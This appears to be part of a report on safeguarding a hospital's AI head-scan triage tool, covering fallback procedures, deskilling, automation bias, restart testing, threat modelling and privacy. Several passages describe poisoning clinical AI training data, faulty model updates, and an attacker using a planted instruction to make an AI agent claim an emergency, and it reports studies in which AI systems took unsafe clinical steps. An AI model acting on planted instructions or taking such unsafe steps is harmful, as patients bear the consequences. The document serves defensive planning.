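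A yearly test is probably not enough for the head-scan tool, because the guide suggests more frequent tests for systems in its high and critical tiers. The guide does not define "competency", but the hospital could measure it by checking, for every bleed that radiologists find, whether the emergency doctor had telephoned before anyone opened the scan. The department could easily keep the necessary records, and they would show how well the fallback works on real patients rather than how well staff remember their training.

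### The queue without flags

The following numbers are invented, except for the tool's detection rate. One radiologist has 20 scans waiting, most of which show other parts of the body. She reads 10 scans an hour, and 10 more arrive each hour. The tool is down when the man who fell has his head scan, so the scan joins the back of the queue and waits two hours. If the tool had flagged it, she would have opened it next, within about six minutes.

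Now suppose the emergency doctors have a rule to phone the radiologist whenever they suspect a bleed. The man is confused after a fall and takes a blood thinner, so his doctor calls, and his scan again waits about six minutes. An older woman with a mild headache gets no such call if her doctor doesn't suspect a bleed. If doctors call the radiologist for about 70% of the patients who turn out to have bleeds, the other 30% still wait two hours.

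The radiologist could instead glance at every new head scan as it arrives, looking only for bleeds. Assuming that she would spot 95% of them this way, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Bleeds moved to the front | Average wait for a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | None | 120 minutes |
| Doctors telephone | 70% | 40 minutes |
| Tool works normally | 87% | 21 minutes |
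| Radiologist glances at every head scan | 95% | 12 minutes |

Glancing looks best, but it takes time from other patients. If each glance takes two minutes, including the interruption, and four head scans arrive every hour, she loses eight minutes an hour and can fully read fewer than nine scans instead of 10. Over a four-hour evening, the queue grows from 20 scans to about 25. An ordinary scan at the back then waits about two and a half hours. Some of those scans may show other emergencies, such as a clot in the lung, that the bleed detector was not designed to find.

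A plan for the radiologist to take over must therefore account for her time. Almost any department could find the hour a day that 30 glances take, but over half of them fall in one busy evening, when she has no time to spare. A second radiologist could clear the extra five scans in half an hour, but only if someone is on call and can read from home.

Telephoning takes less of the radiologist's time than glancing at every head scan, as long as doctors are selective. If they called about every scan, she would have to glance at all of them and answer the telephone as well. The rule works better if doctors also follow it while the tool is running, because they stay in practice and a bleed waits at the back of the queue only if both the doctor and the model miss it. If their misses were independent, this would happen to about 4% of bleeds. The real figure is probably higher, because a small bleed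 can be both hard to see and slow to cause symptoms.

### Whether doctors keep the skill

The 70% in the example could fall if doctors came to rely on the tool. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used such AI performed without it.

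The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, who performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it was introduced and 648 without it in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

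But the study was observational, and other things changed too. In comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The figures also imply that about half of the later procedures used AI. If staff tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the unassisted group. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises case mix, along with seasonal variation and other changes over time, and describes the result as an early signal. Its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

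A study planned in advance could avoid some of these problems. The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* is one such study, and it includes doctors with different levels of experience. It counts colonoscopies that find at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. It also cites recent studies in ordinary practice that cast doubt on how much the AI improves detection. If the benefit is small, even a modest loss of skill would be hard to justify.

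The colonoscopy result doesn't apply directly to head scans, because the radiologist still reads every scan herself and so keeps practising recognising bleeds. But she may lose the habit of looking for urgent cases in the queue, and the emergency doctor may lose the habit of telephoning. The Polish study involved neither habit. Purely as an illustration, if the share of bleeds that prompt a call fell by about a fifth, as adenoma detection did, it would drop from 70% to 55%, and the average wait during an outage would rise from 40 minutes to 57.

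The Council's guide calls this loss "particularly insidious" because it makes the fallback worse over time. A hospital that measured its fallback when it bought the tool might find two years later that its staff no longer have the skills to carry out the same procedure.

### Noticing that the AI is wrong

Automation bias affects doctors while the tool is still on, and can delay the start of the fallback. The Lancet study drew several letters in reply, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In another, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research linking automation bias to "verification complexity", roughly how hard it is to check the machine's answer.

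A radiologist can check a flag from the head-scan tool in seconds, because the scan is in front of her. To check for a missing flag, she would have to open a scan that is still far down the queue, which the tool is meant to spare her. Automation bias therefore seems more likely to hide missed bleeds than false alarms, and radiologists cannot be the only people responsible for detecting the missed bleeds. Testing for this bias requires planting errors while the tool is running, because switching it off would test the doctors' unaided skill instead.

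Thompson and colleagues found that clinicians are quite confident that they would notice false data. Survey respondents rated failures of integrity, such as altered laboratory values, as the most harmful kind of security failure and the least likely. Nine of the 12 interviewees worried about subtle changes but trusted their clinical judgement to catch gross errors. An emergency physician said she will admit a patient who looks sick even when the scan looks normal. Such judgement is a safeguard for the man who fell, since his doctor can see that he is confused whatever the model's output.

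Falling back to human care works less well when the patient shows no sign of the error. One physician said he has no independent way to check a potassium level, and that treating a falsely low one could cause a fatal heart rhythm. Some interviewees thought such failures implausible because an attacker would need medical expertise, but an accident could cause them without any. For example, a scrambled key that attaches flags to the wrong patients would still produce plausible flags.

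Thompson and colleagues asked clinicians about imagined failures of records, scanners and other equipment, but not AI tools. They recruited 11 of the 12 interviewees through professional networks and the survey participants through an online research platform. They did not test whether clinicians could spot false data. The answers show what clinicians believe, which matters because it affects what they check, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors clinicians would catch.

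Earlier simulation studies, which Thompson and colleagues cite, are more worrying for fallback. Clinicians could often recognise that something was wrong with a patient's treatment, but many did not realise that a compromised device was the cause. If a doctor corrects the treatment but leaves the device running, it may harm the next patient.

### Workarounds and what they can break

Clinicians have plenty of practice working without other technology. In Thompson and colleagues' survey, about 84% of those asked about electronic records had experienced downtime at least once a year, as had 62% of those asked about scanners and image archives. When electronic records go down, the most common response is to write on paper. But one interviewee described her last shift on paper as "awful" because nobody was familiar with the process. She tried to give a nurse an order by telephone, and the nurse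 told her she had to write it down.

When the viewing software fails, doctors can also walk to the scanner and check a head scan on its screen to rule out a bleed, according to a physician with experience of reading scans remotely. This would let urgent diagnosis continue if the archive failed together with the AI. But it takes the radiologist away from the rest of the queue, so the hospital would have to include the walking in its estimate of her time.

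Workarounds can introduce new dangers. One interviewee rescanned a patient because the first images were inaccessible, which exposed the patient to more radiation. Another discussed a well-known death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2017. Because the electronic medicine cabinets had persistent faults, the unit had made overriding them standard procedure to restore access to medicines. A nurse who used the override gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, a mistake that the bypassed check might have caught.

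The telephone rule also has a weakness, because telephones can fail. A cyberattack disabled telephones and paging at one interviewee's workplace, and staff sent runners with messages. The head-scan procedure therefore needs a second method, such as a coloured form that the technician carries to the reading room. New staff have to know about it, and informal teaching won't always reach them. A nurse told Thompson and colleagues that she personally teaches newcomers how to work around equipment that often fails, but that teaching depends on her staying in the job.

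### Reviewing patients and restarting

Once the manual procedure is running, staff can review the patients already affected by the fault. Suppose the tool returned wrong results for nine hours before anyone noticed. At 30 head scans a day, about 11 patients were scanned in that time. With a two-hour queue, radiologists have already read most of those scans, and only the last two or three are still waiting. Someone should read these at once, so that any bleed can be treated without further delay. Staff can then use the logs to identify the other patients. The Council's guide assigns the review to clinical, quality and patient safety staff and makes the chief medical officer accountable for it.

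That review should include patients without bleeds who waited longer because falsely flagged scans were read before theirs. If the fault affected a language model that drafts reports, radiologists also need to recheck the reports they signed. A delayed scan was still read properly, but a mistake in a signed report stays in the patient's record and can influence later care.

Before the tool returns to use, the Council's guide requires two tests of the model, one on the original performance benchmarks and one on data representative of the period when the incident happened. The second test can catch a model that still does well on the vendor's old scans but fails on images in the format the hospital's scanner now produces. That test is likely to be small, though, because a three-day incident would include only about nine bleeds. If the repaired model flagged eight of them, its true sensitivity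 could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The hospital should add its own older scans that show bleeds, converted to the new format if the format change was the problem.

After some updates, the guide also suggests a trial in *shadow mode*, in which the model runs on live scans but its results do not affect care. Such a trial would also suit a restart. The hospital could record the flags without moving any scans, then compare them with the radiologists' reports. But collecting 20 bleeds would take another week, during which patients would go without a tool that may be working perfectly. A few test scans are probably enough after a lost connection, but a week in shadow mode seems worth the wait after tampering, especially if the telephone rule is working.

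The guide's table of responsibilities has no separate entry for the decision to restart. It makes the AI program lead and the hospital's chief lawyer accountable for retesting, corrective action and reports to regulators, while clinical leaders only give advice. A lawyer would be an odd choice to decide when radiologists can trust flags again, so the hospital should assign that decision to a named clinician. On the day of the restart, IT staff should send the vendor only new and unread scans. If they sent everything from the outage, results for patients now in the hospital could be delayed behind scans that radiologists read days ago.

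### Practising the loss of the tool

The Council's guide allows either a live drill or a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. A tabletop exercise takes few resources and may reveal that nobody knows who can stop the tool, but it can't show that the queue grows by five scans in an evening. The guide's incident template recommends rehearsing each of six kinds of AI incident at least once every two years, so a hospital that holds one exercise a year would have to cover three kinds in each.

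General advice on hospital downtime supports the live version. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* recommends realistic scenarios that include long outages and partial failures, with a review after each exercise. Sun's talk recommended regular simulation drills and warned that radiologists who work after hours are more likely to encounter downtime and have fewer colleagues to help. Neither source describes a drill in which a hospital lost only an AI tool, or reports the results of any drill.

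The head-scan tool would be fairly easy to test safely. For one evening, the hospital could hide the flags from the radiologist on duty and show them to a second radiologist, who would step in if a flagged scan had waited 15 minutes. Staff would record how quickly they learned that the tool was off, how often doctors phoned about real bleeds and how long the queue became. With 16 head scans in an evening, each drill would include only one or two bleeds, so collecting 20 bleeds would take about a dozen drills. Choosing the evenings at random would make the drills a small trial of what the tool contributes.

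Some drills should be unannounced, to measure how long a silent failure goes unnoticed. In these, IT staff stop the results without warning while the second radiologist watches. Drills also need to be repeated to train all the staff. If the emergency department has 24 doctors and three work each evening, one drill a year reaches an eighth of them, and giving every doctor a turn would take at least eight drills.

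## Assessing the whole path from data to decision

A hospital can test its backups, signatures and telephone rule separately and still not know whether a fault at the vendor would reach a patient. To find out, staff have to follow single faults from one end of the pathway to the other. For the head-scan tool, they could work like this:

1. Draw every route that data takes, including logs, backups and software updates.
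2. Mark each place where control passes to someone else.
3. At each step, ask how each of the six properties could fail.
4. Follow each failure forward until it reaches a patient or something stops it.
5. Name the check that stops it and the person who runs that check.
6. Cause the failure safely and see whether the check works.

Control of the man's scan passes from the hospital to the vendor, then to the company whose computers the vendor rents, and back to the hospital. These handovers need the closest attention because each side tends to test only its own systems, so a broken link between the archive and the vendor can go unnoticed.

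Staff may be tempted to skip the last step, testing the checks, because a diagram looks the same whether or not a check works. For example, only a test will reveal that the alarm for missing results goes to an engineer who left last year.

### What each method catches and misses

Engineers have several established methods for parts of this work. Applied to the head-scan tool, they would probably find different faults:

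| Method | Where it starts | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat | A false server that sends flags to the hospital | Doctors who no longer telephone about bleeds |
| MITRE ATLAS | Known ways to attack AI | Poisoned training scans | A wrong wristband; an expired certificate |
| FDA security views | The device and its connections | One bad update that reaches many hospitals | Too few radiologists at night |
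| Hazard analysis | Harm to the patient | A correct flag that arrives too late | An attack that arranges several unlikely failures at once |
| Safety case | A claim that the system is safe enough | A claim without evidence | A danger that nobody thought to include |

STRIDE and ATLAS are tools for *threat modelling*, which means working out what an attacker could do. Two Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining more access than intended). Assessors check each part of the drawing against this list. The list covers confidentiality, integrity and availability well and accountability in part, but it doesn't cover clinical fallback.

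ATLAS, a catalogue of 167 techniques for attacking AI, is more specific. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes it alongside ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* uses both catalogues to connect real attackers to hospital AI. The researchers collected 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. They assigned the 333 different techniques in these records to five "attack surfaces", or places where an attacker could reach clinical AI. These include the pipeline of health records and training data, the interface through which software sends cases to a model, and the supply chain that delivers models.

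The records describe ordinary hacking, so applying them to AI depends on the mapping between the two catalogues. MITRE published only 33 of the links in that mapping. The researchers inferred the rest by matching the attackers' broad aims, and they acknowledge that these links are weaker. Some of the reasoning is still convincing. For example, 12 of the 44 attackers used valid logins, which would work as well on an AI server as on any other.

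The evidence on the supply chain is less convincing. The study cites a common technique called "Tool" to show the danger of tampered models, but in ATT&CK this means that attackers obtain software for their own use. How often they do this is weak evidence of how often anyone plants a bad model. The study also gives the number of attackers who used the technique as 14 in one place and 16 in another. A hospital could use the mapping as a checklist, but not to estimate how likely each attack is.

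The FDA recommends that manufacturers draw several views of a device's security: the whole system, how an attack could harm many patients at once, the route of software updates, and particular uses. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the guidance has five security objectives: authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. The six properties used here do not list updates separately. This is a gap, because a tool could do well on all six today even if its vendor would need three months to deliver a repair.

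NSF (2026) reports that the February 2026 revision kept the FDA's expectations for threat modelling, security architecture and testing. The vendor prepares the security architecture views for the regulator, so a hospital may have to ask for them in the contract.

*Hazard analysis* starts from harm, whatever its cause. In one version, called STPA, the analyst asks what would happen if each command in a system were missing, wrong, mistimed, or stopped too early or too late. A flag is in effect a command to read a scan first, so the analyst would consider a bleed that gets no flag, a flag on the wrong scan, a flag that arrives after the scan has been read, and a false flag that stays in the queue after the vendor has withdrawn it.

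A *structured safety case* sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence. The claim might be that no patient with a bleed waits more than 30 minutes because the tool has failed. Writing all this down makes missing evidence easier to see, but the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. The Nimrod Review (2009), an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its 14 crew, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had already assumed that the aircraft was safe.

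A hospital could combine several methods, using hazard analysis to find the harms, STRIDE and ATLAS to work out how someone might cause them on purpose, and a short safety case to record why it believes its checks are good enough.

### The head-scan pathway as a table

The table gives one possible failure for each step and property:

| Step | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Data provenance | Accountability | Clinical fallback |
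|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Old images stay on the scanner's disk | Wrong patient's name | Scanner breaks down | No record of the wristband check | Technicians share a login | No plan for sending patients to another scanner |
| Coding and transfer | A name stays in the vendor's copy | Codes match the wrong patients | Link to the vendor breaks | Nothing connects the coded copy to the original | Nobody watches the link | Nobody tells doctors that scans have stopped leaving |
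| Vendor's model | Thief copies stored scans | Update misses thin bleeds | Result arrives after the reading | Result has no version number | Contract sets no deadline for reporting faults | Vendor can't restore the old version |
| Reading queue | Too many staff can see the list | Flag moves the wrong scan | Worklist crashes | No record of the order of scans | Nobody owns missing results | Doctors have stopped telephoning |
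| Reading | Staff open a report out of curiosity | Report goes into the wrong record | No radiologist is free | Log omits whether a flag was on screen | Radiologist signs under a colleague's login | No way to view scans without the archive |
| Treatment | Doctors discuss the patient in an insecure chat | Doctor relies on an old clotting test | Nobody can reach the surgeon | No record of which report the surgeon read | Two teams each expect the other to act | No paper form for urgent orders |

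A hospital is unlikely to test all 36 failures in its first year. It could start with those that would cause serious harm and have no working check. Privacy harms need a separate ranking, because ranking by medical harm alone would put the name in the vendor's copy near the bottom, as that failure does not affect the man's treatment.

The table also lists failures separately, although one fault can involve several cells. If an update causes the system to miss thin bleeds, the harm depends on whether results include a version number, whether the vendor must report the fault and whether doctors still telephone.

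### One faulty update, followed to the patient

Version 3.1 of the model, the faulty update from the provenance example, shows how this can happen. The vendor tests the new version on a collection with few thin bleeds, so its overall accuracy looks normal. The vendor signs the file, and the signature passes every check because nobody has altered the file since. The next morning, the hospital runs its usual test scans, which came from the vendor and all show large bleeds, and the model gets them right.

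On 3 March the man has his scan, and the model returns "checked, nothing found" within two minutes. No alarm sounds, because the result arrived on time. His doctor, used to waiting for flags, doesn't telephone. The radiologist opens the scan 84 minutes later and finds the bleed, but by then the man is harder to wake, and the surgeon has lost time that might have mattered.

Encryption, backups and the alarm for missing results could all have worked perfectly without helping the patient. Only the vendor's tests, the hospital's test scans and the telephone call could have stopped this fault before it made him wait.

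The risk is a chain of *conditional probabilities*, each of which assumes that everything before it has already happened. For a patient with a bleed who is scanned after an update, the chain is

P(harm) = P(F) × P(V | F) × P(T | F, V) × P(M | F, V, T) × P(N | F, V, T, M) × P(H | F, V, T, M, N)

where the vertical bar means "given". The table explains the letters. Its numbers are invented, except that M comes from the earlier example, in which the update caused 12 missed flags among 42 bleeds.

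| Event | If each check were independent | Given what came before |
|---|---|---|
| F: the update makes the model miss thin bleeds | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| V: the vendor's tests miss the fault | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T: the hospital's test scans miss it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| M: the fault leaves this patient's bleed unflagged | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| N: no doctor telephones | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| H: the longer wait causes harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
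| Whole chain | About 9 in a million | About 87 in a million |

Only T and N differ, but together they make the risk ten times as high. The hospital's test scans might catch 90% of faults in general, but they catch a much smaller share of the faults the vendor has already missed, because the hospital's and the vendor's scans came from the same place. The value for H should also come from patients with thin bleeds, who may tolerate a delay better than others.

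The harm behind the low figure of 87 in a million would come all at once, after a faulty update. With these numbers, about one update in 200 would put a faulty version into use. The hospital could then expect about 0.7 harmed patients in the two weeks before the vendor noticed. If the vendor served 100 similar hospitals, about 70 patients would be harmed in total.

The chain also shows which improvement would help most. If version 3.1 misses about 70% of thin bleeds, three test scans with thin bleeds would reveal the fault about 97% of the time. Adding them would lower T from 0.5 to about 0.03 and cut the overall risk by 94%. Persuading doctors to telephone more often would cut the risk by only 17% if it lowered N from 0.6 to 0.5. To test the new scans, the hospital could ask the vendor to run them through a version the vendor knows is faulty.

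### Why clinician review is not an independent check

The tool's main danger is a late diagnosis, which the radiologist can't prevent by reading every scan. Her reading prevents a wrong diagnosis, but she finds the man's bleed only after he has waited. Adding her to the chain as a final check with a small chance of error would therefore leave out the harm from the delay.

The emergency doctor can act in time, but her errors are related to the model's. Suppose 40% of bleeds are thin. Thin bleeds are harder for the model to detect and may cause milder symptoms, so doctors might telephone for 40% of patients with thin bleeds and 90% of patients with other bleeds. This gives the overall rate of 70% used earlier. An assessor who relied on that rate would put the chance of no call at 0.3, but it is 0.6 for the patients affected by this fault. If the doctor waits for the flag before deciding whether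 to call, her errors depend even more on the model's.

Reviewing a language model's draft also invites automation bias, because the reviewer usually reads the model's answer before forming her own. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. A reviewer who independently caught 95% of them would have let through about six. The figure is second-hand and does not measure how many patients came to harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that review catches nearly every error.

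### A correct diagnosis after unsafe steps

If the hospital judged the pathway by its final reports, it would count the man's case as a success, because the radiologist's diagnosis was right. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they replayed 300 patient cases to AI systems one stage at a time. Each system received only the information available at that stage, then chose tests and treatments and decided whether to send the patient home. Clinicians rated a sample of the decisions for potential harm.

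In cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The share was 76.2% for records from a US hospital and 39.6% for written teaching cases. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out something urgent. One system, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

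No patient received this care, so the percentages describe potential harm. They are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the Chinese figure of 42.9% to 66.9%. The main results include no comparison with the patients' own doctors, who may also have taken some unsafe steps. In a pilot, ten clinicians rated the harmfulness of the same 50 errors, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

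Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to a decision. For 150 errors, they compared a bare instruction to reconsider with a prepared correction that explained the problem. The instruction fixed 24.8% of the errors by the next stage, and the explained correction fixed 73.6%. But within two stages, a new, unrelated safety problem followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare instructions. A "reject" button is therefore a weak check on an AI agent, and the person who corrects the agent also needs to look at what it does next.

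In this study, a language model's harm ratings classed 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for clinicians' ratings. A hospital that used a model for this task to save clinicians' time might therefore get a different estimate of harm.

### Averages and minimum thresholds

Once staff have traced the failures, somebody has to decide whether the tool is good enough to use. A common approach is to score each property from 1 to 5 and take the average. If a tool scores 5 on five properties and 1 on clinical fallback, its average is

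(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 6 ≈ 4.33

which looks excellent. But when the tool stops, nobody knows how to find the urgent scans, and strong encryption does not make up for that. The table compares it with a tool that scores 4 on everything:

| Rule | Five 5s and a 1 for fallback | Six 4s |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| Average with fallback counted twice | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 |
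| At least 3 on every property | Fails | Passes |

Counting fallback twice puts the tools in a more sensible order, but the tool without a fallback would still pass if the hospital required an average of 3.5. Setting a minimum score for each property prevents this. Assessors may then be tempted to raise a 2 to a 3, so each score needs a definition that someone can check. For example, a 3 for fallback could mean that staff on every shift have completed a live drill within the past year.

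*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* uses a weighted average of this kind. Its score combines resistance to two attacks that alter a model's input, resistance to membership inference, and how closely predicted probabilities match real outcomes. A model that leaks information about patients in its training data could therefore make up some of the lost points if its predicted probabilities are accurate. The weights come from an earlier paper by the same researcher, which has not been peer reviewed.

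The study mainly tested whether AI agents could carry out such an audit from written instructions. Two of the three models did so in every run, while the third sometimes failed, in one case because it added up the score wrongly. This suggests that agents could do some of the technical testing that hospitals lack the staff for. But the instructions described each attack in detail and the researcher already knew the right answers, so the result does not show that an agent would find an unfamiliar fault. The audit did not cover availability or clinical fallback.

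### Whether thresholds shut out small hospitals

Minimum thresholds can keep a useful tool out of a hospital that would benefit from it. A small hospital that does six head scans a day would see about 220 bleeds a year, and the tool would flag about 190 of them. If the fallback rule required a second radiologist on call and the hospital couldn't afford one, those patients would still wait in order of arrival.

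The Health Sector Coordinating Council lets small hospitals decide when they need a formal AI committee, but it gives having any high-risk or critical system as an example of a reason to form one. The head-scan tool alone would meet that standard.

A hospital can avoid some of the difficulty by setting thresholds for results instead of resources. Requiring doctors to report at least 70% of bleeds by telephone costs little compared with employing a second radiologist. Several small hospitals could also share one assessment of the vendor, then test only their own connections and staff.

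The threshold for fallback can also depend on how long a hospital has used the tool. If the tool fails in its first week, patients return to the queue used the week before. A failure becomes more dangerous as doctors stop telephoning, so a small hospital could start with a six-month exception and count the calls every month.

These replies are weaker for confidentiality. If the vendor stores scans insecurely, patients at a small hospital lose as much privacy as patients anywhere else, and no local procedure can protect them. A fixed minimum for confidentiality seems right, even if it sometimes keeps a tool out of use.

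### Stopping a suspect model or isolating a device

Some conflicts between properties remain even when every score is high. Shutting down a suspect model protects integrity at the cost of availability. Suppose its sensitivity has fallen to 60%. Using the earlier queue, in which urgent scans wait six minutes and others wait two hours, the average waits for patients with bleeds would be:

| Choice | Average wait |
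|---|---|
| Tool off, no telephone rule | 120 minutes |
| Tool on, no telephone rule | 52 minutes |
| Tool off, doctors telephone | 40 minutes |
| Tool on, doctors telephone | 20 minutes, or longer if both miss the same bleeds |

If missed bleeds are the only fault, the best option with these numbers is to leave the tool on and start the telephone rule. If the hospital suspects an attack, it also has to consider that an intruder could use the connection to reach other systems.

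Cutting connections can itself cause harm. In *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack spreading through 100 imaginary devices and services. Some of these mattered more because clinical protocols (set procedures for treating patients) depended on them. When the researchers raised that dependency from 0.2 to 1.0, the technical exposure stayed at 25.5, but their index of clinical impact rose from 1.0 to 7.6.

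The difference follows largely from their formulas, since the impact index multiplies by protocol dependency and the exposure measure leaves it out. The simulation therefore illustrates the sensible idea that equally exposed devices can matter very differently to patients, but does not provide evidence for it. The researchers assumed the settings, and five of the six researchers work at one company, MediTechSafe.

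Patel and colleagues also simulated isolating the most clinically important devices first. Isolating up to ten devices at the start left an impact index of 3.4, compared with 4.2 after a delay of two rounds. But the simulation counted no harm from disconnecting a device, even though care depended most on the devices isolated first. In a real hospital, this order might disconnect a drug pump before a billing computer. Patel and colleagues warn that their ranking does not show when isolation is safe.

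They recommend deciding in advance which connections staff can block immediately and which require a clinician's agreement. Staff could block the link to the head-scan vendor immediately, provided doctors can start telephoning at once. Blocking the connection to the image archive requires a clinician's agreement, because the radiologist needs the archive to read every scan.

### Privacy, logging and the search for poisoned data

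A log that lets an auditor follow the man's scan also reveals that he had one, what the radiologist found and who treated him. The hospital can reduce this exposure by giving outside auditors coded records and keeping the key. It can also limit their access to full records to the cases they need to investigate.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues more broadly that privacy law hinders the detection of poisoning. To detect an attack in which hundreds of paid patients recite scripted symptoms, a hospital would have to compare visits across patients. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and EU law restrict such comparisons, and that a hospital may need the results of a comparison before it can justify making one.

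US law is more permissive than this suggests. HIPAA lets a hospital use its own patients' records without their permission for "health care operations", which include quality assessment and auditing. A search for tampered records that could harm patients would very probably qualify, although staff must use only the information they need. The Security Rule also requires hospitals to review their system activity logs regularly.

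Searching across hospitals is harder. HIPAA generally lets a hospital share identifiable records for another hospital's quality work only if both have had a relationship with the patient. But a vendor that serves several hospitals may combine their records to analyse their operations if its contracts allow it. The head-scan vendor could therefore search records from many hospitals for groups of patients whose bleeds the model misses. The search would be less reassuring if the vendor itself was the source of the poisoning.

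In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices, but it depends on EU or national law, so whether it applies can differ between countries. Abtahi and colleagues also mention "legitimate interests" as a legal basis, but public authorities can't use it for their official tasks, so a public hospital would probably need another.

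They also cite Article 22 of the GDPR as a reason why automated pattern analysis may need explicit consent. That article covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A program that marks odd records for a security analyst would not normally make such a decision, but one that automatically refused appointments to patients flagged as suspicious might.

Abtahi and colleagues concede that both laws permit this kind of processing and that the obstacles are mainly operational. They add that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. This is plausible, but they support it with a 2019 article on medical privacy and give no figures from hospitals. Their claim seems strongest for searches across institutions and weakest for a hospital examining its own training data.

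### Emergency access and paper records

Strict access rules can also delay care. Suppose the man needs surgery, but the only available neurosurgeon normally works at another site and her login does not open this hospital's scans. Waiting for an administrator to grant access could take more time than the tool saved. HIPAA requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining electronic patient information in an emergency, and many systems provide "break-glass" access. The surgeon gives a reason and sees the scan immediately, knowing that someone will review her access later.

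Reviews of emergency access have to be feasible. A privacy officer can examine every case if staff use it twice a week, but probably not if they use it 40 times a day, and use that frequent means the ordinary rules are too strict for the work. The override at Vanderbilt became dangerous partly because faulty equipment had made it routine. AI agents should not have emergency access at all, since an attacker could use a planted instruction to claim there was an emergency.

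During an outage, the technician carries a coloured paper form with the man's name and "possible bleed" on it to the reading room. Anyone who finds the form on a desk can read it, and no log will show who did. Leaving off his name would protect his privacy but make it easier to confuse him with another patient, which is why hospitals normally use two identifiers to match a patient.

The form could carry his name, his hospital number and the words "read first", but not his history or suspected diagnosis. Staff could number the forms, collect them at the end of the shift and enter the details into the patients' records once the system is working again. A missing number would show that a form had not been collected. Some risk to confidentiality remains, but accepting it seems better than having an urgent scan that nobody knows about.

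### Whether whole-pathway assessment reduces harm

No published study seems to have shown that any method of assessing the whole pathway predicts or reduces harm to patients. The case for these methods rests on reasoning and on their use in other industries. The healthcare threat mapping still needs to be compared with live hospital data, and Patel and colleagues say their simulation does too.

Directly proving that assessment reduces harm would require a very large study. Suppose faults in an AI tool harm 2 in every 1,000 patients with bleeds, and a good assessment would halve that. Researchers would need about 23,500 patients with bleeds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital in the example sees about 1,100 a year, so the study would need roughly 43 similar hospitals for a year, and more if results varied between hospitals.

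A smaller study could test whether assessments find the failures that exist by having two teams assess the same tool independently. If one team listed 30 failures, the other listed 25, and 10 appeared on both lists, they would have found 45 between them. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, would put the total at 30 × 25 / 10 = 75, which leaves about 30 that neither team found. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious failures.
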